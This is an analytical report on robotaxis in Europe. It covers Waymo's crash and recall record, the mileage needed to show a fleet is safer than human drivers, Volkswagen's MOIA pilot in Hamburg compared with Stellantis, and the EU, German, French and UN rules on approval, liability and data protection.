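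A separate objection is that ordinary drivers have older cars, many without automatic emergency braking. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with claims for recent car models. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for damage and 90% fewer for injury. The injury result rests on only two Waymo claims, and Waymo co-wrote this study too, with the insurer Swiss Re. But liability claims depend on who was to blame, so they are a useful check on crash counts, which include accidents that other drivers caused.

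### Recalls and failures

Average crash rates can obscure specific situations that the software handles badly. Waymo has recalled its fleet several times, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software misjudged how the pickup would move. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles. It recalled 672 in 2024 after a car hit a telephone pole, and 1,212 in 2025 because its cars could run into gates and chains. Cars with the same software may all repeat a misjudgement, as the two in Phoenix did, while one human driver's mistake rarely affects the next driver. A single software update can also correct the whole fleet.

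Waymo's problem with school buses has been harder to fix. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been injured, but said its cars should behave better. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations even after Waymo updated the software, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

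Also in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Using a model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The comparison is fair on reaction time, but it assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17. A careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough. British regulators will ask a similar question, because their standard is a "competent and careful" driver.

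Some failures obstruct traffic without injuring anyone. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge in these requests created a backlog. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services", so it has reason to ask how a London fleet would cope with a similar power cut.

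### How many miles would prove that robotaxis cause fewer deaths?

The London Assembly (2026) listed a January 2026 Bloomberg article, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, in its notes for a hearing on robotaxi safety. Waymo's evidence suggests that its robotaxis do cause fewer injuries than human drivers, but human drivers kill people so rarely per mile that it is still hard to tell whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths.

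If human driving causes r deaths per mile and a driverless system is equally dangerous, the chance that the system covers m miles without a death is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm is about 3. By this "rule of three", a company needs about 3/r miles without a death before it can say with 95% confidence that its system is no worse than human drivers.

Britain had about 4.8 road deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2024, according to the Department for Transport. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance needed, about 625 million miles. Rounding the rate to 5 deaths per billion gives 600 million.

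Waymo's 217 million miles are about a third of that. Vehicles with the average British death rate would cause about one death on average over that distance, with a 35% chance of causing none. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 625 million in roughly two more years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

The calculation also assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the British rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so a strict comparison should include this death. Including it raises the distance needed to about 990 million miles.

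A newcomer can't reach these numbers in the short term. If all 15 of Uber and Wayve's London cars drove ten hours a day at an average of 20 miles per hour, they would cover about 1.1 million miles a year and take more than 500 years to get there. Miles driven with a safety driver wouldn't count anyway, because the driver can prevent crashes. A driverless fleet of 1,000 cars, driven as much as Waymo's, would take about nine years.

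Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner because they are more common. If human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 4.2 million miles, a company would have to drive about 12.6 million miles without one to pass the same test. A fleet of 200 driverless cars could do that in about 11 months, and a test based on minor crashes would take even less time.

This shortcut can mislead because software may not have the same mix of crashes as people. A system could be excellent at avoiding low-speed bumps and still, very occasionally, fail to recognise a person at high speed. Regulators can reasonably use a low rate of minor crashes as early evidence, but they should also look at the types of crashes and how the software behaved in near misses.

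### Would the American record carry over to Europe?

The London Assembly's committee doubted that Waymo's advantage would carry over to London, but part of it should. Waymo's software does not get drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, and the sensors that detect a cyclist in San Francisco will also detect one in London. Waymo has also been testing in Tokyo, where traffic drives on the left as it does in Britain.

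But human drivers in Britain are harder to beat on safety. The United States had about 12 road deaths per billion miles in 2024, two and a half times the British rate. Suppose Waymo had as many serious crashes per mile in Britain as in America, and the human rate of serious crashes was lower by the same proportion as the death rate. Waymo would then have about 84% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, down from 94% fewer in America. That is still a large benefit, but it could be smaller if London's streets are harder for Waymo to drive on.

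In the study by Kusano and colleagues, Waymo's crash reduction was largest for collisions with other vehicles at junctions and smaller for those with cyclists and motorcyclists. London has many more people on two wheels than most American cities, so the average reduction there could be smaller even if the reduction for each type of crash stayed the same.

Differences in road rules would also make driving easier for Waymo in some respects and harder in others. Britain has no equivalent of the American rule about stopping for school buses, so Waymo's best-known failure, breaking that rule, would not recur there in the same form. In Germany, drivers may pass a stopped school bus that has its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace, so the software would need a different rule for Munich. British pedestrians can legally cross most streets wherever they like, which makes their movements harder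 to predict.

Driverless pilots in London would eventually provide local safety evidence, but perhaps less than people expect. If serious crashes are rarer in Britain than in America by the same proportion as road deaths, a company would need to drive about 31 million miles without one to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hypothetical pilot with 100 cars, each driving as far as Waymo's do in America, would take about four and a half years to cover that distance, but a pilot permit lasts at most 18 months.

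## What is Volkswagen offering through MOIA?

MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, wants to sell transit agencies and ride-hailing companies such as Uber most of what they need to run a robotaxi service. The package combines a self-driving electric van, the ID. Buzz AD, with fleet-management software and support for the people who run the fleet. Waymo, by contrast, operates its own service, and Wayve sells only driving software.

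In December 2026, MOIA was carrying passengers in Hamburg with a safety driver aboard. It hopes to get European approval for driverless trips in 2027.

### What a customer would get

MOIA started in 2016 as a ride service, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026), and still runs shared vans with human drivers in Hamburg. The self-driving ID. Buzz AD has a longer wheelbase and a higher roof than the ordinary ID. Buzz, plus backup systems for braking, steering and power. It seats four people, according to MOIA's *Autonomous ridepooling*. It has 13 cameras, nine lidar units and five radars.

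The driving system comes from Mobileye. electrive's *Fully autonomous ID. Buzz AD from VW subsidiary Moia is now ready* (2025) reports that MOIA adds software that directs the fleet, monitors safety, helps passengers and connects to a customer's existing booking app. MOIA also offers to prepare the operator's staff, from simulation and training to live monitoring of the vans.

This could suit a bus company that has passengers, depots and an app but has never fitted a self-driving system to a vehicle. MOIA runs the Hamburg service itself, but its broader business model is not to operate robotaxis, according to The Next Web's *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*. So the pilot is partly a demonstration for future customers.

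Volkswagen controls the van and the fleet software, but Mobileye supplies the driving system. In *Is MOIA Being Shut Down?* (2026), the technology author Mario Herger argues that this puts investors off, because Mobileye decides how fast the system improves and how much money goes into it. Mobileye also plans its own robotaxi fleet in the United States, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. It could then compete with the companies MOIA wants as customers.

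### The Hamburg pilot

On 15 July 2026, MOIA began taking bookings from selected Hamburg residents who had registered in advance. Employees and a few invited participants had been riding since 2025, according to MOIA's *Autonomous Mobility in Hamburg* (2026). Rides are free, and passengers book them in MOIA's app. MOIA also planned to add the service to hvv switch, the city's public transport app (MOIA, 2026).

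Passengers going the same way share a van, which picks them up and drops them off at set points instead of at their doors. Sharing would make the vans better for traffic than ordinary taxis, but not everyone likes riding with strangers. Messe Frankfurt reported that MOIA's vans were not always full in everyday use.

The pilot opened with up to five vans in about 10 square kilometres, covering parts of the Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek districts. MOIA intends to expand to ten vans and about 36 square kilometres. It would then have one van for every 3.6 square kilometres, compared with one Wayve car for every 130 square kilometres in London. The Hamburg vans repeatedly drive the same streets, which is a good way to learn one area thoroughly but gives little evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

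The pilot is part of ALIKE, a research project led by Hamburg's transit operator, Hochbahn. ALIKE began in October 2023 with a budget of €52 million, half of it from the federal government, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. The project also includes ten Hochbahn shuttles made by Holon, which Hochbahn employees may start riding in January 2027. The budget comes to €2.6 million for each of the project's 20 vehicles. Much of that presumably pays for research, software and staff rather than the vehicles themselves, but spending at this level shows that the pilot is still far from being a commercial business.

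Several thousand people had joined the waiting list by mid-July. By 3 December, more than 1,000 people could book rides, and a MOIA spokesman told the news agency dpa that the tests were going to plan. MOIA does not appear to have published how many rides these users have taken or how often the safety drivers took over.

There is little other public evidence. In March, TÜV Nord relayed initial reports that safety drivers had to intervene in only a few cases. It cited reports by the newspaper Bild that the vehicles changed lanes smoothly and gave cyclists plenty of room, and by the broadcaster NDR that the sensors recognised pedestrians in pouring rain. These impressions are encouraging, but without the distance driven, we can't tell how often drivers intervened.

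### Driving errors and MOIA's replies

The best-documented complaint comes from the cyclist who watched a van hold up the left lane in Hamburg. David Gölnitz of MOIA said a solid centre line is often the reason. But according to Messe Frankfurt, the cyclist also said on their podcast that the van finally signalled left and stopped on the right, which a solid line doesn't obviously explain.

Gölnitz said a van can also stop when pedestrians walk briskly towards a red light without slowing down. A human driver would usually guess that they will stop at the kerb, but the van cannot predict this with certainty, so it waits.

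Katrin Leicht, who works on vehicle approvals at TÜV Nord, thinks it is right that the vans request a person's approval before breaking a traffic rule. That works well for ten vans, but with a thousand, MOIA would need enough staff to answer all the requests quickly. Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut produced more requests than its staff could handle.

Messe Frankfurt also wrote that, in theory, software makes a mistake only once because it then learns. Waymo's repeated failures around school buses, even after a software update, suggest that this is too optimistic. Angry motorists sent no more than a dozen complaints between 2023 and October 2025, but this is not very reassuring either, because MOIA's Hamburg test fleet had been driving only since November 2024 and most people stuck behind a van probably don't complain.

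### Contracts and plans in other cities

MOIA's plans outside Hamburg involve much larger numbers. The table draws on The Next Web for Orlando, S&P Global's *MOIA America and Uber begin testing autonomous ID. Buzz robo-taxis* for Los Angeles, and the electric-vehicle site evmagz for Berlin. MOIA's July announcement mentions Norway but gives no partner or number. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Place | Partner | Vehicles | Timetable |
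|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Hochbahn and the city | Up to 10 | Passengers since July 2026, with safety drivers |
| Berlin | BVG, the city's transit operator | – | Passenger trial planned for early 2026, running into 2027 |
| Norway | – | – | Preparing for passengers in July 2026 |
| Los Angeles | Uber | About 10 in tests, over 100 planned | Tests since April 2026, launch planned by the end of 2026, driverless rides after 2027 |
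| Orlando | Beep, a shuttle operator | Up to 5,000 over ten years across the partnership | Launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |

The Berlin plan resembles Hamburg's. Selected passengers were to ride free between about 80 stops in a 15-square-kilometre area, but only on weekdays between 9:00 and 16:00. In July, MOIA said its sites outside Hamburg were still preparing for passenger pilots, so the Berlin trial probably did not start in early 2026 as planned.

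Volkswagen announced its partnership with Uber in April 2025. In mid-November 2026, about six weeks before the launch target, Stumpf's *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi* still described MOIA as testing in Los Angeles.

None of the larger numbers appears to be a firm order. Beep's 5,000 vans is a maximum over ten years. That averages at most 500 a year, which would use only a modest share of a production line's capacity.

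The largest plan for the ID. Buzz comes from the American company May Mobility, not MOIA. In November, May announced that it wanted 10,000 self-driving ID. Buzz vans on the road by 2031, running May's own driving software. It intends to start road tests in early 2027 and deliver the first vans to customers by 2028. Volkswagen would gain if May bought the vans, but MOIA would face a competitor selling rides in nearly the same vehicle. May has completed about 600,000 commercial driverless rides in the United States and Japan, according to Stumpf.

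Demand in Germany is uncertain too. Hamburg's transport senator, Anjes Tjarks, has set a target of 10,000 autonomous shuttles in the city by 2030. But according to TÜV Nord, the transit operators of Berlin, Hamburg and Munich together aim to have only about 2,000 autonomous vehicles by 2035. Private companies could make up some of the difference, but they might not use MOIA's vans.

### A timetable that keeps moving

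Volkswagen began testing self-driving vans in Munich in 2021. In July 2024, Carsten Intra, who then ran its commercial vehicle division, planned to start trials with selected passengers later that year and, if they liked the service, open it to everyone in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *VW to Test Driverless ID Buzz Van With Passengers on Board*. But the first selected passengers did not ride until 2025, and in December 2026 MOIA was still deciding who could book.

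The date for removing the safety driver has also slipped. Under MOIA's earlier timetable, according to Herger, the first driverless trips were due by the end of 2026. Volkswagen now expects Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority to approve driverless operation in Hamburg by 2027. In July, Lahiri wrote in Euronews that certification was highly unlikely before 2027, which matches MOIA's own target.

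Leicht is more cautious. The transit operators plan to start regular service in 2028, but Leicht says nobody can reliably predict whether they will, because the manufacturers first have to prove that their vehicles are safe. Even if MOIA gets its approval on time, it intends to start regular Level 4 service with a limited group of people, who will have to apply.

In June 2025, electrive reported that the van was ready for series production, but Volkswagen's Hanover factory is not due to start building it in series until 2027. ALIKE has been extended by about eight months and now ends in June 2027. If the approval comes later than that, the supervised vans will need more funding to keep running.

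### Volkswagen and Stellantis compared

Volkswagen and Stellantis both rely on other companies for Level 4 driving software, but Volkswagen has taken on more of the service. MOIA supplies the fleet software and trains operators, while Stellantis would mainly sell vehicles and leave Uber or Bolt to handle the riders. Volkswagen is also further along in testing.

| | Volkswagen | Stellantis |
|---|---|---|
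| Vehicle | ID. Buzz AD, series production due in 2027 | L4-Ready Platforms: a van and the future STLA One |
| Service | MOIA in Hamburg, customers elsewhere | Uber, Bolt or another operator |
| Level 4 software | Mobileye | Wayve, Nvidia or Pony.ai, depending on the project |
| Stage in Europe | Carrying passengers with safety drivers | Preparing a pilot in Luxembourg in June 2026 |
| Largest stated number | Up to 5,000 vans with Beep over ten years | 5,000 vehicles for Uber in the US at first |
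| Main costs | Vehicle, fleet software and MOIA's operations | Vehicle platforms |

Stellantis has more choice of software, but Volkswagen may be catching up. In June, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) reported that Volkswagen was ending its automated-driving alliance with the supplier Bosch. The partnership had become too expensive, according to Schwuchow's *Volkswagen* (2026). In early October, Der Spiegel reported, citing insiders, that Volkswagen had chosen Wayve instead. WinFuture's *Wayve gegen Nvidia* (2026) reports that Wayve beat Nvidia in competing demonstrations and that Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad is to integrate the system.

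*Wayve In, Mobileye Out?* (Herger, 2026) takes the Spiegel report to mean that Volkswagen will drop Mobileye, and asks whether Volkswagen still needs MOIA. This probably reads too much into the report. Schwuchow presents Wayve as the replacement for Bosch, whose alliance with Volkswagen concerned private cars, not robotaxis. Volkswagen does not appear to have announced a software change for MOIA's vans.

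Volkswagen's approach could still change. Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* on 23 October that Volkswagen's van division had shown a "flexible" self-driving ID. Buzz built on Nvidia's Hyperion. Stellantis uses the same computers and sensors in several of its robotaxi projects, so each carmaker may be moving towards a van that can work with several software suppliers.

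Volkswagen is more exposed to the cost. It wanted to bring partners into MOIA, but *MOIA* (2026), an article on the site FinanzNachrichten, reports that the last two candidates for a joint venture withdrew in September. Herger names Uber and Lyft among the companies that Volkswagen approached. Uber's refusal, which suggests it doesn't want to share MOIA's losses, is particularly awkward because Uber plans to use MOIA's vans in Los Angeles and has invested in Wayve.

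Herger also says that Volkswagen meant to use the proceeds to support its own finances instead of investing them in MOIA. If so, a new shareholder would have had to fund MOIA's development separately. Volkswagen has abandoned a self-driving project before. In 2022, it and Ford stopped funding the developer Argo AI after Volkswagen had spent several billion.

Stellantis could lose money on platforms that nobody orders, and its stake in Wayve could fall in value. But the platforms use the same vehicle bases as ordinary vans and cars, and Stellantis doesn't have to pay for a robotaxi operating company while it waits for approval.

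### How Volkswagen could lose its lead

Among European carmakers, Volkswagen is ahead because it has a purpose-built vehicle, a pilot with passengers and years of experience running shared rides. MOIA also works closely with Hochbahn, so it knows what a transit agency needs. Stellantis would need time to match this, even if Wayve's software were ready now.

MOIA's lead does not extend to driverless operation. Pony.ai and Verne have already carried invited passengers in Zagreb with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo aims to open a driverless service in Munich by the end of 2027, the same year MOIA hopes to get its approval. Waymo would arrive with far more driverless experience than Mobileye's system has gained in Hamburg, where every passenger trip so far has had a safety driver.

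MOIA may have to compete even in Hamburg, its home city. After years of backing mainly its own shuttles, the city's transport authority invited eight robotaxi providers to talks on 4 November about who might run driverless taxis there and on what terms, according to Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern*. Hamburg is aiming for 10,000 shuttles, so it has good reason not to wait for one supplier.

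Volkswagen could also decide to stop funding MOIA. In September, Herger predicted that Volkswagen would either close MOIA or sell it to a competitor. By early December it had done neither, and MOIA was admitting more passengers to the pilot. But a transit agency that wants to run MOIA's vans for a decade would need some assurance that the company will keep supporting them.

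## What must a robotaxi clear before it can run in the European Union?

EU rules cover the vehicle, while each member state decides whether it may drive with nobody in the driver's seat and how it may carry paying passengers, so no single EU licence allows a company to run robotaxis. Germany has had a law on driverless vehicles since 2021, which makes it a good example of the whole process.

Suppose Stellantis fits Wayve's software to electric Peugeot vans, and Uber buys 50 of them to run without drivers in a German city. The companies have not announced such a plan. Under German law, they would have to complete five steps.

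| Step | Who is responsible | Who decides | Main legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Stellantis, most likely | Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), or its counterpart in another EU country | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
| Operating area | Uber, as the vehicles' keeper | An authority chosen by the federal state | Road Traffic Act (StVG), section 1e |
| Technical supervision | Uber | No separate licence, but Uber must appoint qualified people | StVG, sections 1d and 1f |
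| Insurance | Uber | The registration office checks that cover exists | Compulsory Insurance Act (PflVG) |
| Passenger transport | Uber | The local licensing authority | Passenger Transport Act (PBefG) |

### Approving the vehicle

Under type approval, a manufacturer proves one model safe and can then sell identical vehicles. Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, sets out how authorities approve the automated driving system itself. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that shuttle between fixed points, and automated valet parking. The van would belong to the first group.

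According to TÜV Nord, the manufacturer first has to document its development process and safety concept, which a technical service such as TÜV Nord then assesses. The inspectors then test emergency braking on a closed site and watch how the vehicle handles signs, traffic lights and pedestrians on real roads. Rain and snow can be simulated once the simulation's results are shown to be reliable. The inspectors also check how the vehicle handles faults. If a computer fails, the vehicle must stop somewhere safe and not, for example, on tram tracks, says Katrin Leicht of TÜV Nord.

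The regulation suggests a rough safety target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 5 deaths per billion miles, almost the same as the British rate for all road traffic in 2024. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. A fleet of 1,500 vans driving ten hours a day would take about five and a half years. The KBA therefore has to judge the safety argument before there is enough road data to confirm it, and that argument is harder to make for an end-to-end model like Wayve's.

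The European Commission changed the regulation in March 2026. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the manufacturer must have arrangements, which may include contracts, with every organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the driving system, so that safety management covers them all. Stellantis would need such arrangements with both Wayve and Uber. Their partnership is loose, and a non-binding memorandum that leaves the details for later would probably not be enough.

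### From an approved van to a paying passenger

In Germany, an approved vehicle may drive itself only in an approved operating area. Uber would have to get its area approved by the authority that the federal state has put in charge. Approval depends on whether this type of vehicle can cope with every traffic situation in the area. TÜV Nord calls this step a special feature of German law and completely new to the state authorities. Lawmakers have not specified which tests it requires, and Leicht's team was helping to draft rules for them in March 2026.

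This makes Wayve's tour of 500 cities somewhat less impressive. Software that needs no map lets a company start testing in a new city sooner, but the operator still needs a separate approval for each area, from an authority that may never have handled such a request.

Next, Uber would need people for what German law calls technical supervision. A supervisor does not drive and can work from a control centre. When a van is stuck, the supervisor approves or rejects the manoeuvres suggested by its driving system, as the operators of Volkswagen's vans do in Hamburg. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the driving system, and must contact the passengers if the van makes an automatic emergency stop. The law does not specify how many vehicles one person may supervise. Uber would want each person to supervise many vans, since a service with one supervisor per van saves no labour.

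Since 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving, in which a person in a control centre steers the vehicle. *17 EU member states eye 'cross-border' autonomous driving tests* (electrive, 2026) describes the new ordinance as a way for autonomous vehicles to hand over control in complex situations. A remote driver could free a stuck van this way but, unlike a technical supervisor, would then have a driver's duties.

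Insurance is the easiest requirement to meet on paper. The keeper of any German vehicle needs liability cover, and for a driverless one the policy must also cover the technical supervisor. Setting the premium is harder because no German insurer has years of claims data from driverless taxis.

Lastly, Uber needs a licence to carry passengers, as it would with human drivers. The Passenger Transport Act has several categories, and none fits a robotaxi perfectly. A hire car, the usual category for Uber's partners, must generally return to its base after a trip unless it has received another booking, which could mean a lot of empty driving for a robotaxi. A taxi may wait in the street for its next customer but must charge local fares. Vans that pool passengers can use a newer category, in which the city can require a minimum degree of sharing. They can also run as part of public transport, which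 a transit operator would probably prefer.

The city therefore has a say in the passenger service, but not in whether the braking system is good enough. London's transport authority and national inspectors divide responsibilities in a similar way.

### The limit of 1,500 vehicles a year

Regulation 2022/1426 allows robotaxis only under a "small series" scheme, which exempts driverless vehicles from some rules written for ordinary cars if no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type are registered in the EU each year. It does not yet permit mass production.

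The European Commission intended to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024. In May 2025, it promised the European Parliament that it would lift the production limit for valet parking that year and for the other uses by 2026 (European Commission, 2025). That December, Commission officials spoke of completing the Level 4 framework by 2027, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

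So far, the EU has removed the limit only for valet parking, where cars park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour, through an amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026. The limit appears to have still applied to robotaxis in early December.

The EU's cap of 1,500 vehicles per type per year does not hold Europe back today, since the passenger services in Zagreb, London and Hamburg each started with 15 vehicles or fewer. It would start to matter once a successful service tried to expand. Even if every ID. Buzz AD registered in the EU from 2027 went to Hamburg, the city would have only 6,000 of the 10,000 shuttles it wants by the end of 2030. The consultancy BCG expects 120,000 robotaxis in Europe by 2035, according to Katanich. To reach that under the cap, carmakers would need about nine types, each selling 1,500 vehicles every year from 2027.

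A carmaker deciding now whether to design a robotaxi has to consider those later years. The cap should hurt Stellantis less than a company that builds a vehicle only as a robotaxi, because Stellantis's robotaxis would share a base with ordinary vans and cars.

### The United Nations rules

The more promising route to large numbers is through the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, which a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted in Geneva on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must monitor it after launch and store data. CTV News reports that manufacturers must also have their safety processes audited and provide evidence that the system "poses no unreasonable risk".

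The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Members of a 1958 agreement, including the EU, Britain and Japan, recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not members, and they voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. If Britain approved Wayve's driving system under the 1958 agreement, other members applying the rules should accept that approval, but Germany, for example, would not have to accept one from China.

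The version with mutual recognition is to become UN Regulation 185. It includes cars, vans, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the rules count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. That is unlikely after a unanimous vote, so the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027.

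Even then, a manufacturer could not sell unlimited numbers of robotaxis across Europe without further rule changes. Many older vehicle rules were written for a human driver who sits behind a wheel and watches warning lights and mirrors. By June, expert groups had proposed 92 amendments to 88 UN regulations to accommodate automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission would probably also have to add robotaxis to the EU's list of vehicles eligible for unlimited production. In 2026 it updated that list only for driver assistance and valet parking.

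Regulation 185 would also leave the later German steps in place. Uber would still need an approved area, supervisors and a passenger licence.

### Do European rules require a safety driver?

EU law does not, in general, require a robotaxi to have a safety driver on board. The Commission's 2026 amendment states that EU law has allowed "driverless vehicles for specific use cases" onto the market since 2022. EU law also defines a fully automated vehicle as one built to move without a driver's supervision, so requiring a safety driver in every such vehicle would make little sense. AFP's report in The News in June that European regulations require one is therefore wrong as a general statement.

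The claim is much closer to the truth for tests, which national law governs. Section 1i of the German Road Traffic Act allows a company to test an unapproved autonomous vehicle only under the constant supervision of a qualified person on site. In practice, that person usually sits in the driver's seat. Every robotaxi carrying passengers in Germany in 2026 was still at this stage and had a safety driver on board.

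Once the vehicle and its area have approval, the technical supervisor can work from a control centre and the seat can be empty. There is no fixed time for moving from one stage to the other. TÜV Nord's figure of two years is a forecast that depends on manufacturers proving their vehicles safe.

Other countries have different rules on when a robotaxi can run without a safety driver. Croatia let Pony.ai and Verne carry invited passengers in Zagreb without one while the rides were still tests. So a company that wants to remove the safety driver quickly may have good reason to start outside Germany, even though Germany has the more complete law.

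### France and Spain

France also wrote its rules in 2021, in an ordinance in April and a decree in June, and they have applied since September 2022. A company seeks approval for an "automated road transport system", which combines the vehicle, its route or zone, the control centre and the operating procedures. An accredited outside body reviews the safety file, and the organiser of the service, often a local transport authority, then decides whether to open it. In Germany, separate authorities approve the vehicle and the area where it operates.

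France and Germany also assign responsibility differently. French law can hold the manufacturer criminally liable if its fault causes an injury while an automated system is driving. German law puts most day-to-day duties on the keeper and the technical supervisor. If Uber moved its 50 vans from Cologne to Lyon, the safety file and contracts would need to change, but the steering and brakes would not.

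A national law has not been enough to bring robotaxis to France. In June, no trials were scheduled there, according to The News. The country's planning commissioner, Clément Beaune, blamed the EU for "lagging behind", although French companies had been able to use France's own rules for almost four years.

Spain has much less law on robotaxis. In July 2025, its traffic authority, the DGT, opened a national programme called ES-AV for testing automated vehicles. At the time, Spain had no statute for regular driverless taxi services, so a company could get permission for a trial without knowing what it would need to operate commercially afterwards. Uber and WeRide still announced a trial in Madrid, but buying a few hundred cars would be risky without knowing those requirements.

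### The declaration of 8 June 2026

In Luxembourg on 8 June, European transport ministers signed a joint declaration on cross-border testing to try to bring these rules closer together. The European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026) names 18 signatories, which is every EU member except Spain, Portugal, Denmark, Latvia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Romania, Bulgaria and Malta. electrive and Katanich counted 17, and Katanich's list omits Lithuania.

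Germany, France and Luxembourg drafted the text, which is not legally binding. The signatories agreed to work on common principles for approvals and to coordinate their test permits. A parallel group, which includes cities and regions, is to organise deployments in public transport and freight.

The Council of the European Union's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the work "will strive for mutual recognition of approvals" and builds on existing national rules. The ministers promised much less than AFP had reported beforehand, which was that the new approach would spare companies from seeking approval country by country. Until countries change their national rules, a German test permit is valid only in Germany.

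As a first measure, the EU set aside €20 million for digital infrastructure across the continent, less than half the budget of the ALIKE project in Hamburg.

Spain signed in September. Portugal, Slovakia and Norway followed at the end of the month, bringing the total to 22, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026). Norway is not in the EU, but its signature may be more useful in practice than some of the others because MOIA was preparing a passenger pilot there.

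### Later European initiatives

The European Commission's *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative* (2026) describes a programme, launched on 23 June, for cities that want autonomous vehicles on their streets. In October, Stellantis, Bolt and Greater Paris proposed a trial in an application to a Commission programme of this kind, presumably ADACities. A city can offer depots, bus links and local knowledge, but it cannot approve a driving system, so ADACities is more likely to help a company at the end of the process than at the start.

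Late in 2026, Estonia, Austria, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain also asked the European Commission for harmonised rules on autonomous vehicles, according to 24 Orë's *Shtatë vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome* (2026). Germany and France, which already have detailed national laws, are not among the seven. Smaller countries have more to gain from common rules, because few companies would go through a separate approval process to reach a market the size of Latvia's.

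The request does not oblige the Commission to act. If the Commission did propose a law, the Parliament and the member states would have to agree on the text, which usually takes more than a year. Changing the small-series limit should be quicker, since the Commission can amend its own technical regulation with the support of a committee of national experts.

### Who pays after a crash?

If one of the 50 vans hit a cyclist, the cyclist would normally claim from Uber's insurer. The keeper of a German vehicle is liable for injuries that its operation causes, even if nobody made a mistake. For autonomous vehicles, lawmakers doubled the liability cap to €10 million for deaths and injuries. TÜV Nord expects that operators will usually be liable, and that manufacturers will take over liability if a technical fault is proven.

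A defect should become easier to prove under a new EU product liability directive, 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. That date is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The new directive treats software as a product, a point the 1985 directive left open. The cyclist, or an insurer that has paid the cyclist, could therefore pursue Wayve for defective driving software as well as Stellantis for the finished van. If both were liable, either might have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the other.

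Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect was likely. The cyclist would not have to identify which of the model's several billion parameters caused the defect. To rebut the presumption, Wayve would need good records of what its model perceived and planned.

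The manufacturers remain responsible after they sell the van. Wayve can be liable if it sends out an update that makes the software worse at recognising cyclists, or if it fails to provide a needed safety update. The directive does not cover Uber's lost fares while the van is off the road, or damage to a vehicle that Uber uses only for business. The companies would have to divide those losses in the contracts they have yet to sign.

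### Cameras in the street and in the cabin

A robotaxi films everyone it passes, and faces and number plates count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company cannot ask each pedestrian for consent, so it would most likely rely on its "legitimate interest" in driving safely, which it has to weigh against the pedestrians' right to privacy. It would also have to assess the privacy risks before it started, because its robotaxis would film public places systematically and on a large scale.

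Using a camera image for a fraction of a second to avoid someone is easy to defend, but keeping the video for years to train a driving model is a different purpose and needs its own justification. Blurring faces would help, but it could also hide which way a pedestrian is looking, which may show whether they are about to step into the road. Wayve depends on varied driving data, so this question affects its product more directly than Stellantis's.

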